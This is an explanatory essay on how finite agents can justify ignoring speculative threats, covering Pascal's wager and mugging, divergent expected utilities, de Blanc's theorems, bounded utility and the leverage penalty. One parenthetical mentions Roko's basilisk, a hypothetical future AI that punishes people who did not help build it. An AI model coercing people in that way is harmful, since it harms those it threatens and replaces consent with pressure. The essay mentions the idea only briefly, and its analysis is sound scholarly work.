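# How finite agents can justify ignoring an endless supply of speculative threats

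## What is the problem with speculative threats?

A speculative threat is a claim that some power will impose a harm unless an agent does what the power demands, supported only by the fact that somebody has asserted it or can imagine it. Examples include a stranger's threat to destroy a distant galaxy unless he gets five dollars, and a daydream about a god who tortures everyone who eats breakfast. Almost everybody ignores such threats and thinks it sensible to do so. But expected utility theory, the prevailing theory of rational choice, seems to imply that ignoring them is not sensible. The theory weighs how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is, and since an imagined outcome can be arbitrarily bad, a large enough threat appears to outweigh any amount of disbelief.

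### Credence, utility and limited time

The theory starts from two sets of numbers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) defines roughly as follows. A utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. A credence, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the agent believes that the world is in a given state. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all the states, of credence times utility:

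EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

On this theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the simple case of a bet on a fair coin that costs a dollar and pays three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. Playing has an expected utility of (½ × 2) + (½ × −1) = ½ and not playing has 0, so the agent should play. The same rule makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 units exactly as bad as losing one unit for certain, which seems harmless when the gambles are small.

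The formula also assumes that the agent can finish the sum. Real agents are resource-bounded, meaning that they have limited time, memory and computing power. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak called this the "finitary predicament". Even a modest-sounding demand of rationality can be far beyond such agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives Cherniak's example of checking that 140 logically independent beliefs do not contradict one another. An ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to go through all 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², combinations of true and false. (The entry describes these as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs; the larger figure is the number of rows in a truth table.)

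### From Pascal's wager to the mugging

The oldest well-known argument of this form is in Pascal's *Pensées* (1670). Pascal argued that everyone has to bet on whether God exists ("you must wager. It is not optional"), that the stake is finite, and that the prize for betting correctly on God is an infinitely happy life. If p is the reader's credence that God exists and f₁ is the finite value of having wagered for a God who does not exist, then wagering for God has an expected utility of ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero. Wagering against God has a finite expected utility if the penalty for it is also finite.

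Philosophers disagree about whether the unbeliever's "misery" is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ian Hacking reads it as damnation, Michael Martin gives it a value of negative infinity, and Howard Sobel takes it to be finite. Sobel's reading fits Pascal's remark that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect, and it makes the wager mostly a promise. But promises and threats enter the calculation in the same way, since a forgone reward and a suffered punishment both create a gap between the value of complying and the value of refusing.

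Pascal's wager depends on an infinite prize, but that prize also undermines the argument. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek noticed that any plan with some chance of ending in a wager for God also has infinite expected utility. This includes tossing a coin to decide, or ignoring the question and going out for a hamburger, if there is any chance that the diner will end up a believer anyway. Pascal's calculation therefore ranks all these plans equally. The possibility of rival gods is a further problem. These difficulties might suggest that the calculation would work if all the values in it were finite.

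In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars. If refused, the stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside the simulated universe we supposedly live in to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, with that many threes. The stranger's number has one more arrow and is vastly larger, but it is still finite.

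Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, posed the problem for a machine that forms its beliefs by a bounded version of Solomonoff induction. This is a formal version of Occam's razor in which each hypothesis is a computer program. The program's prior, meaning the credence it gets before any evidence comes in, halves with every additional bit of length. The prior depends only on length, so a program's running time and memory use don't lower it, however large they are. Adding another arrow therefore lengthens the program slightly and lowers the prior by a modest factor, but raises the number of victims by more than anyone could write down. Yudkowsky granted that "magic powers" are much more complex than the two short words suggest, and that the prior must be very small. He then imagined a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible is long. Multiplying that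 probability by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

A person would laugh and assume that the mugger is a philosopher after easy money. A program that multiplies complexity-based priors by numbers of lives has no way to dismiss the threat unless someone programs one in, and Yudkowsky could not say what it would be. He also saw that appealing to opposite threats would not be enough by itself, because unless the tiny probabilities cancelled exactly, the remaining difference would determine what the machine did. He offered no solution, and said that he would doubt his grasp of rationality before he paid.

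Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, replaced the threat with a promise and the giant number with one small enough to write out. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks a fictional Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably answers that a man who might just possibly return 100 livres is much less likely to return 20,000, which he probably doesn't have. The mugger can't persuade Pascal as long as Pascal's credence drops this quickly when the promise grows.

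The mugger gets further by claiming to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" whose magic can supply any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives a credence of one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) to the claim that the mugger has such powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. After Pascal has settled on this credence, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. The offer has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days. Pascal wonders aloud whether he is confused about infinity, the mugger assures him that the powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

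The mugger's argument in the dialogue relies mainly on two assumptions. This Pascal has an unbounded utility function, with 2,000 happy days worth exactly twice as much as 1,000, and he commits to a credence before he hears the number. If both assumptions hold, *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on possible solutions, points out that the mugger can repeat the offer until Pascal is broke, or ask for something worse than money, such as help with a bombing or a lifetime spent searching the Bible for hidden messages. The argument doesn't depend on magic either. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) presents a sequel in which the mugger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act affects it. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) presents another, in which a friend advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he has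 miscalculated his expected utilities.

### Why the supply never runs out

Every such threat posits a punishment scheme, which consists of a demand, a harm that follows disobedience, and a mechanism by which some power would detect the disobedience and inflict the harm. In Yudkowsky's case the demand is five dollars, the harm is 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths, and the mechanism is a computer outside our universe.

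Anyone can vary the harm, the condition for punishment and the mechanism without limit. For every scheme that threatens a given number of deaths, there is another that threatens twice as many. A power that punishes payment is as easy to describe as one that punishes refusal to pay. The debate about Pascal's wager already includes such a power in Martin's "perverse master", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions. This god punishes the people who wager for him and rewards the people who don't. The mechanism can just as easily be a demon as a computer, and James Cargile showed in 1966 how easy it is to invent new powers by proposing, for each real number x, a god who likes contemplating x more than any other activity.

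Every act, including doing nothing, therefore violates infinitely many demands. An agent cannot give in to all the threats, because they contradict one another. It cannot examine them all either. A computer could finish checking 140 beliefs given enough time, but a machine that checked a trillion schemes a second would always have infinitely many left.

### A worked example

Smaller numbers make the structure easier to see. Suppose that obeying a stranger's demand costs 10 units of utility and that he threatens a harm of 10¹⁵ units. The agent's credence that the threat is real and that obeying would avert it is 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. Both halves of that condition matter. As a reader objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the mugger might kill his victims even after payment, or spare them without it, and obedience deserves credit only for harm that it actually prevents. Setting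 aside harm that would come either way, and for the moment any power that punishes obedience, the comparison is:

| State of the world | Credence | Obey | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat is real and obeying averts it | 10⁻¹² | −10 | −10¹⁵ |
| Anything else | 1 − 10⁻¹² | −10 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | −10 | −1,000 |

Obeying averts an expected harm of 1,000 units for a price of 10, so the formula favours it by 990.

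An agent who wants to refuse by the same formula needs a credence below 10 ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁻¹⁴, or one in a hundred trillion. Someone who made judgements that reliable all day for a lifetime would not expect to get one wrong, and Bostrom's mugger reminds Pascal that people are fallible. Even if the agent is that confident, the stranger can raise the threatened harm to 10¹⁸, and refusal then requires a credence below 10⁻¹⁷. The agent can keep refusing only if its credence falls at least as fast as the threatened harm grows.

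The case for obeying rests on four assumptions: that harms as large as 10¹⁵ units exist on the agent's scale of value, that one in a trillion is a reasonable credence, that no opposing threat offsets this one, and that expected utility is still the right guide when probabilities are this small. Anyone who wants to justify ignoring the stranger has to reject at least one of these assumptions or show that a finite agent may decline to do the calculation.

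### Asserted threats and imagined ones

Another reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that it doesn't matter whether the stranger actually said anything. For all anyone knows, typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might cause endless suffering somewhere outside our universe, but it might equally prevent it, and nobody refrains from typing them. The reader asked why withholding five dollars should be different. Someone replied "Because he said so", since people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others objected that generalisations about people apply poorly to a being with powers from outside the universe, and that a mugger without such powers has already told an outrageous lie for profit.

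I think the reply survives these objections, at least in part.

The lie makes the mugger's claim less credible, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite claim, that paying him would cause the deaths. As one participant in the same discussion said, there is no obvious reason for anyone to torture people only if the money is paid. The mugger's assertion also needs very little weight to matter. If an agent in the worked example began with equal credence in a power that punishes refusal and a power that punishes payment, testimony that raised the first credence just over 10⁻¹⁴ above the second would make paying the better bet.

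Threats that nobody has asserted lack even this slight support. They need not balance perfectly, since some are simpler to describe than others and a prior based on program length would favour those. The two sorts of threat cause different difficulties, however. Asserted threats arrive one at a time, from somebody who may profit by them, and the danger is exploitation. Imagined threats profit nobody, but there are infinitely many of them, and an agent who took them seriously would never finish deliberating. (Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who knew of it and did not help to build it, is harder to place, because the threat would have to work through the victim's own reasoning.)

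### Ideal reasoners and finite ones

What a reasoner with unlimited time and memory should do about the stranger is a different question from what a person or a real machine may do, though the two are easily confused. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long disagreement about how such questions are related. Some philosophers treat the ideal reasoner as the standard that everyone else should approach as closely as they can, so an adult who checks many beliefs for consistency is more rational than a child who checks few. Others argue that "ought" implies "can", so rationality does not require anyone to check 140 beliefs completely, because nobody is able to. They can add that every known reasoner has a body and therefore limits, which makes it doubtful that anyone understands what an ideal reasoner would be like.

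If an ideal reasoner would pay the stranger, then on the first view a person who walks away has made a mistake, though perhaps a forgivable one. If an ideal reasoner would refuse, a finite agent can adopt that conclusion without repeating the infinite reasoning behind it. The harms on the endless list may also have no well-defined total, in which case even unlimited computing power would not yield an answer, and a finite agent would have nothing to approximate.

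## Can the expected harm of every possible threat be added up?

When the harms have no upper limit, the expected harms of all the punishment schemes on the endless list often have no sum, so even an agent with unlimited time and memory couldn't add them up. Expected utility theory, however, assumes that this sum exists.

### Credences shrink, but harms can grow faster

Suppose that the schemes are mutually exclusive, so that at most one of them is true. (A world with two punishing powers counts as a scheme of its own.) Their credences then add up to at most 1. No more than ten schemes can have a credence of 0.1 or above, no more than a thousand can have a credence of 0.001 or above, and so on, which means that the credences have to approach zero. The products of credence and harm are under no such constraint. Let the nth scheme have a credence of 2⁻ⁿ and threaten a harm of 4ⁿ units. The credences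 add up to exactly 1, but the nth product is 2⁻ⁿ × 4ⁿ = 2ⁿ:

| Scheme | Credence | Harm | Credence × harm | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 2,046 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 1.1 trillion | 1,048,576 | 2,097,150 |

Each scheme is less likely than any before it and still contributes more than all of them together.

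The harms don't have to grow this fast for the total to be infinite. If the nth harm is 2ⁿ, every product equals 1 and the total is still infinite. With gains instead of harms, this is the St Petersburg gamble, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units if that takes n tosses. The total is finite only if the credences shrink sufficiently faster than the harms grow. Harms of 1.5ⁿ, for example, give products of 0.75ⁿ, which add up to 3.

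An infinite expected harm gives the agent no reason to obey anybody. Every act has its own endless list of possible threats against it, so obeying and refusing can both have an expected value of minus infinity. Infinite values also hide differences that should matter, as in Pascal's wager. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that the standard theory gives the same infinite value to a St Petersburg gamble, a 50% chance of one, and one with all its utilities doubled. By the same reasoning, an agent would gain nothing by halving the probability of every threat on the list.

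The same work describes a repair that uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. A half chance of the gamble is then worth half as much as the gamble itself. But the repair gives up the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. That axiom implies that even a very good prize stops being worth a gamble once its probability is low enough, so it would help justify dismissing threats because they are improbable.

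### Threats against obedience

The agent needs the difference in expected harm between obeying and refusing. Schemes that punish refusal count in favour of obeying, and schemes that punish obedience count against it. If the expected harm from each group adds up to infinity, the difference is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing Expectations*, constructed a gamble that shows how bad this can get. In their Pasadena game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the payoff is (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/n, which is a gain of 2 units after one toss, a loss of 2 after two, a gain of 8/3 after three and a loss of 4 after four. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

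1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

The game can describe threats if the positive terms represent schemes that punish refusal and the negative terms represent schemes that punish obedience. If the agent adds them in the order shown, the total approaches 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and it should obey. If it repeatedly takes one positive term and then four negative ones, the total approaches 0. With five negative terms after each positive one, the total approaches about −0.11, and the agent should refuse. Each of these sums includes every scheme exactly once. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to negative infinity, so there are always enough of either kind left to move the total toward any value.

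One possible reply is that there is a right order in which to add the outcomes. *Putting Expectations in Order* (published online in 2022) argues that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order, and that its real problem with the Pasadena game is that it gives several conflicting verdicts. Nover and Hájek reject a privileged order. Even if the reply works for the game, it seems much weaker for threats. The coin tosses at least happen in a sequence, whereas an agent could list imagined gods and demons by complexity, by size of harm or by when somebody thought of them.

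Another proposal, from Kenny Easwaran, values a single play of the Pasadena game at its "weak" expectation, which is roughly a figure that the average payoff over a long run of plays will very probably be close to. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (Alexander 2011) uses a modified version of the game to argue that this figure can be a very poor measure of a single play's value. The proposal is even harder to apply to threats, because we can't rerun the universe many times. If a punishing demon exists, he exists on every occasion, so the occasions don't average out.

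The axioms of decision theory don't supply the missing number either. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report a proof by Terrence Fine that the standard axioms allow an agent to assign any finite values to the Pasadena, St Petersburg and Altadena games. The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with every payoff raised by one unit, so the axioms allow an agent to value the Pasadena game more highly even though it pays less than the Altadena game however the coin lands.

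Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, compares a sure 100 units with the Pasadena game, whose expectation is undefined, and concludes that a rule of maximising expectations permits either choice because it ranks neither above the other. By the same reasoning, the rule would permit an agent to ignore threats whose total expected harm is undefined. But it would also permit the agent to hand over its wallet or give up breakfast, so this is a weak justification for ignoring the threats.

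### De Blanc's theorems

These examples use hand-picked credences and harms, but the mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that the same problem arises for a large class of priors.

His first theorem is in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). The agent faces an unknown environment, which takes in a number and returns a number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem makes three assumptions:

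- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the observations so far.
- Each of these has a positive credence, and a program can calculate a positive lower limit for that credence from the hypothesis's description. The prior itself need not be computable.
- The utility function is unbounded, and its size stays above that of some unbounded function that a program can compute.

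Under these assumptions, the series for the expected utility of the new input does not converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof relies on the fact that short programs can have enormous outputs. If we number all the programs, we can define B(n) as the largest output among the first n, ignoring any that never finish. B resembles the "busy beaver" numbers of the mathematician Tibor Radó. For any computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n.

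De Blanc then turned each program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis matches everything the agent has observed, and it predicts an outcome for the new input whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. The conversion is mechanical, so a program can calculate a lower limit for the credence of each hypothesis. One divided by that limit is therefore computable, and B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time it does, credence times utility is at least 1 in absolute value. A series with infinitely many terms that large can't converge in any order.

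This is worse than the Pasadena game because the terms here don't shrink towards zero. Gathering evidence doesn't solve the problem either, since the hypotheses that cause it are consistent with every observation the agent has made.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. If utility is unbounded above, in the sense that a program can certify arbitrarily high levels from finite stretches of experience, every policy's expected utility is either undefined or plus infinity. A corollary covers threats of unlimited harm, where utility is unbounded below in the same sense. Every policy's expected utility is then either undefined or minus infinity. If utility is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility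 is undefined.

However, the corollary does not directly address the problem of threats, because the environments in de Blanc's proof do not depend on what the agent does. The harm is the same whether the agent obeys or refuses. Since such harms give the agent no reason to prefer either act, it could try to leave them out and compare the acts under each hypothesis separately.

We can close this gap by changing each harmful environment so that the harm follows only if the agent refuses to pay, and something harmless happens otherwise. The new environment is as computable as the old one, so its credence has a lower limit of the same kind. For infinitely many of these environments, the difference between paying and refusing is again too large for the credence to offset. Environments that punish payment work the same way. The expected difference between paying and refusing then contains infinitely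 many terms of at least 1 in each direction, so it has no defined value either.

De Blanc thought his most doubtful assumption was that utility depends only on perceptions, which he compared to caring about one's perception of one's family and friends and not about the people themselves. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens people whom his victim will never perceive, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that case, though de Blanc suggested that the argument might extend to wider classes of utility function. He also mentioned that an agent could avoid the theorem's conclusion by considering fewer hypotheses or by having a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if the utility of a history is the length of the shortest program that generates it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. An agent could also reject the lower limits on credence by using a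 prior that penalises large stakes. De Blanc suggested that the simplest approach was to use a bounded utility function.

### What a bound achieves

A utility function is bounded if, for some number M, every outcome has a utility between −M and M. The sum of each outcome's credence times its utility then also lies between −M and M, because the credences add up to at most 1. The order of addition doesn't affect the sum either, because rearranging a series can change its total only if the absolute values of its terms add up to infinity.

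In the example at the start of this section, suppose that no harm can count for more than a million units. The first nine schemes keep their full harm and contribute 1,022 units of expected harm. From the tenth scheme onwards, the harm stays at a million while the credences continue to halve, so these infinitely many schemes together contribute only about 1,953. The total expected harm is about 2,975 units.

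Bounded utility is also the standard view among decision theorists. Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that it follows from the continuity axiom once the theory allows gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. If there were an endless sequence of prizes, each at least twice as good as the one before, a St Petersburg gamble over them would have infinite expected utility. Any chance of playing that gamble, however slight, would be better than any finite prize, which continuity forbids. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises another argument, from Robert Aumann. If utilities were unbounded, for any chance of death short of certainty there would be some prize good enough to make taking that risk preferable to a long and happy life, and few people believe that such a prize exists.

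But a bound stops the mugger only if it is low enough. In the previous section's example, obeying meant losing 10 units, and the agent had a credence of 10⁻¹² in the threat. That agent will refuse every threat if no harm can count for more than 10¹³ units. Suppose one death counts for a million units. Ten million deaths then reach the bound, so the extinction of humanity would count for no more than the loss of ten million people. The bound could be higher if the agent's credence were lower, but then the refusal would depend largely on the low credence.

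Kosonen adds that even a bounded agent would pay the mugger some small amount, because a tiny chance of avoiding the worst possible outcome is still worth something. The agent wouldn't lose all its money to a single threat, but it might if the mugger kept repeating the threat.

### A chain of swaps

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, set out the general price of refusing to be moved by long odds. Imagine somebody on their deathbed with a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the prize by 100 and the probability of getting it by 0.99:

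| Swaps | Prize (years) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 500 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0066 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00004 |

Every swap looks like an excellent deal. After 1,000 of them, the ticket has about 4 chances in 100,000 of being worth anything, and its owner will almost certainly die at once. (In Beckstead and Thomas's own version the prize grows tenfold, the probability falls by 0.1 per cent, and 50,000 swaps leave a chance of less than one in 10²¹.)

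There are three ways to respond. Somebody who would accept every swap, however long the odds, is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless and Kosonen and others call fanatical. Somebody who declines at some point is timid, because some prize must be so good that no larger one would compensate for a slightly lower probability. The only remaining option is to give up transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to do. Given expected utility theory, recklessness amounts to having unbounded utilities and timidity to having bounded ones, but the trilemma doesn't presuppose the theory, so an agent can't avoid it by evaluating gambles in some other way.

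The same kind of chain can be built for harms, starting with a certain year of misery and multiplying its length by 100 and its probability by 0.99 at each step. If every step makes the prospect worse, then a 4 in 100,000 chance of 10²⁰⁰⁰ years of misery is worse than a certain year of it, and an agent should accept the year to avoid the chance. Longer chains give the same result for any probability above zero, including the tiny probability that a mugger's threat is real. Someone who would never give in to the mugger must therefore hold that, at some step, neither a hundredfold increase in suffering nor any larger increase outweighs a one per cent fall in its probability.

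Beckstead and Thomas think this is very hard to defend. In one of their arguments, a raffle gives a 0.1 chance of drawing a golden ticket, which saves 1,000 lives. In a second raffle, the ticket is just as likely to be drawn and usually saves 10,000 lives, but there is a one per cent chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. The second raffle is surely better. Each further change of this kind multiplies the number saved without a fault by ten and reduces the number saved with a fault by one. After 1,000 changes in total, the raffle gives a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves no one if the fault occurs. Someone who is timid at this point has to say that the final raffle is no better than the original, although every change looked clearly worth making.

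A bound also makes the value of an act depend, strangely, on distant events. If past or far-off events have already brought the value of the world close to its upper limit, lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty adds almost nothing, though it would add a great deal in a less fortunate universe. A lower limit has a worse consequence. Kosonen imagines a coin toss in which heads produces a large number of unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. If those lives already bring the world close to the lower limit, it can be better to add vastly more unhappy lives on heads in exchange for a second lollipop on tails.

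Kosonen's main objection concerns people who think that one population is better than another whenever it contains more total well-being. They can have bounded utilities only by applying a function that flattens out as the total grows. Suppose the function is w/(1 + w), where w is the total, and only Alice's well-being is at stake. She can have a well-being of 1 for certain, or a coin toss between 2.1 and 0. The coin toss is better for Alice if higher expected well-being is what is good for her, since its expected value is 1.05. But the certain option has a social utility of 0.5, while the coin toss has an expected social utility of only about 0.34. The theory therefore ranks the certain option higher, even though it is worse for Alice and better for nobody. Kosonen shows that the conflict also arises if Alice is averse to risk. She doesn't conclude that people should discount small probabilities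 instead, because that policy runs into the same conflict.

Unbounded utilities also have serious problems. A St Petersburg gamble is better than every prize it can produce, so its owner can be exploited. Kosonen describes an agent who holds such a gamble with one unit added to every prize. Whatever the agent wins, it will then pay $100 to exchange the winnings for a fresh gamble. The agent foresees this and pays $50 in advance to prevent the offer, although it could have kept its gamble for free by declining to trade.

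The choice between these drawbacks seems to depend on what the agent cares about. There is quite plausibly a limit to how much extra years of life are worth to the person who lives them, and an agent whose own preferences are like this can refuse the mugger in good conscience. But muggers also threaten to harm other people, and it is much less plausible that the ten-billionth victim of torture matters less than the first. An agent that adopts a bound only to make the sum converge has changed its stated values to avoid a mathematical problem.

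### Would unlimited computing power help?

If utility is unbounded and the prior meets de Blanc's conditions, the sum of expected harms never converges, and a faster computer can only add more terms. A person who walks away from the mugger without doing the calculation therefore hasn't missed a correct total, because there isn't one. But walking away still needs some other justification, since an undefined total gives no more reason to refuse than to pay.

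Work on idealised agents supports this. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment. Its rewards come from a finite set, and it discounts later ones so that the total is always finite, so its utility is bounded. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to other utility functions and proved that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Continuity here means that events far enough in the future make arbitrarily little difference to utility. Because their agent has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, any continuous utility function on its histories is also bounded.

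Bounded utility alone doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. For example, an agent might be offered a prize that gets slightly better every day, up to some limit, but that it loses if it waits forever. Waiting one more day before claiming it is always better, so there is no best policy, even for an agent that can compute anything.

If utility is bounded and the total exists, computing power helps, and a finite agent may not need much of it. Suppose the agent's credence in the nth scheme is 2⁻ⁿ and its limit on harm is a million units. All the schemes after the fortieth then add less than a millionth of a unit to the total, so the agent can stop there and know how little it has missed. Few agents have credences that follow such a simple rule, though. Even with the exact total, the agent might still have to pay the stranger if its limit on harm is high and its credence in the stranger's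 threat doesn't fall as the threat grows.

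## Does a larger threatened harm deserve a smaller probability?

A stranger who threatens to kill ten people is easier to believe than one who threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. If an agent's credence in a threat falls at least as fast as the threatened harm grows, the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number, and the agent can refuse to pay without bounding its utilities. Priors with this property are easy to write down, but it is harder to find a reason for adopting one other than that it lets the agent keep its money.

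### Stating the odds in advance

Bostrom's Pascal gets into trouble because he commits to a credence before he hears the offer. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), a reply in the same issue of *Analysis*, compares this to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. In an equivalent variant, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1, which is true whenever m is larger than n. Pascal's credence corresponds to 1/n and the mugger's promise to m. Baumann answers that Pascal can't determine the probability until he knows what the mugger is promising.

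*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the mugger would use the same magic whatever the size of the reward, so Pascal's credence should depend on how likely the magic is to exist, not on the amount promised. One commenter replied that even if Pascal gives a credence of 10⁻³⁰ to the claim that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, he should be about 80% confident that the mugger will keep a promise to do an easy card trick. The author answered that a mugger can do card tricks without magic, so the example doesn't apply to promises that need it.

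The card trick shows that the credence should depend on the promise, but Baumann's reply needs more than that. If Pascal has some positive credence that the mugger can and will deliver any finite reward, his credence in each particular reward can't be lower than that, unless hearing the promise makes him doubt the mugger's powers. It might well do so, since liars tend to promise large rewards, and Hiller and Hasan (2023) add in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that someone with such powers would hardly bother with a wallet. But the wallet consideration lowers his credence by roughly the same factor whatever the promise, and the mugger can make up for any fixed factor by promising more. For Pascal's doubt to keep pace, every tenfold increase in the promise would have to multiply the odds that the mugger is lying by about ten, which is a strong claim about how liars and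 people with such powers behave.

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal picks a credence that falls as the promise grows. His credence that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss is 1 ÷ (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so the expected value of any promise is less than a millionth of a day. The mugger's boss then tells Pascal that if the mugger was going to promise x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues will silently promise the same. Pascal had guessed that the mugger would promise x days with a probability of 1/2ˣ, which cancels the factor of 2ˣ. Each possible value of x now contributes x ÷ (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) days to the expected value. This contribution approaches a millionth of a day as x grows, so the total is infinite. It remains infinite even after being divided by 1,000 quadrillion to account for how unlikely the boss's story is. Pascal can make the sum converge by replacing x with 2ˣ in his formula, but he admits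 that he has no other reason for the change, and the mugger calls it ad hoc.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson offered a general reason for assigning a smaller probability in an October 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*. He suggested that states in which many people are hurt should have a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky (2013) developed this into a "leverage penalty" in *Pascal's Muggle*.

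Suppose one person's decision determines the fate of N other people. Only one of these N + 1 people is in control, or a few if several decisions share the control. Someone who doesn't yet know which of them they are should therefore assign a probability of about 1/N to being the one in control. The penalty lowers the probability that any given person holds such a position, but not the probability that the position exists.

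The expected harm then doesn't depend on the size of the threat, because a credence of 1/N multiplied by N lives is one expected life. Evidence that is L times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't raises the agent's credence to about L/N and the expected harm to about L lives. A mugger therefore can't increase the expected harm by threatening 3↑↑↑4 lives instead of 3↑↑↑3, but can increase it by providing better evidence.

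One expected life for five dollars is still a bargain, however. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that haggles, and happily pays a penny for a chance of saving one five-hundredth as many people, since the penalty makes that smaller rescue 500 times as likely. The sum doesn't converge either. Schemes with N victims, N + 1 victims, N + 2 victims and so on each contribute one expected death. (The numbers 1/N, 1/(N + 1), 1/(N + 2) and so on also add up to infinity, so they can't all be credences in mutually exclusive schemes.)

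Yudkowsky therefore applies the leverage penalty on top of the usual penalty for complexity. A scheme that threatens N lives and takes k bits to describe gets a prior of about 2⁻ᵏ/N, so its expected harm is about 2⁻ᵏ lives. In Solomonoff induction the terms 2⁻ᵏ add up to at most 1, so the total expected harm is finite. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits, the expected harm from refusing him is about 10⁻³⁰ of a life.

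A penalty based on the number of people doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, who promises the extra days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky suggests applying the same reasoning to any events linked by cause and effect. Very few moments in history can each determine 10¹⁸ later days, so a moment picked at random is very unlikely to be one of them. This version also works against the boss, because it depends on the total number of days at stake, including those her 2ˣ employees promise. But it doesn't penalize a threat to make one second of one person's pain N times worse, so anyone who believes that pain can get worse without limit needs a different reply to that threat.

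Ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty when the stakes are astronomical but not far larger. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within our reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that whether they do depends on the hundred billion people who have ever lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of those people is around 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Human eyes send the brain roughly a million bits a second, so a look around the room is enough if experiences like ours are rare elsewhere.

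### Large claims with large errors

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reaches a similar conclusion from the unreliability of estimates. He begins with BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A few enthusiastic reviews should not move anyone far from what they expected beforehand, and the formula gives a beer with three five-star reviews a score of 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

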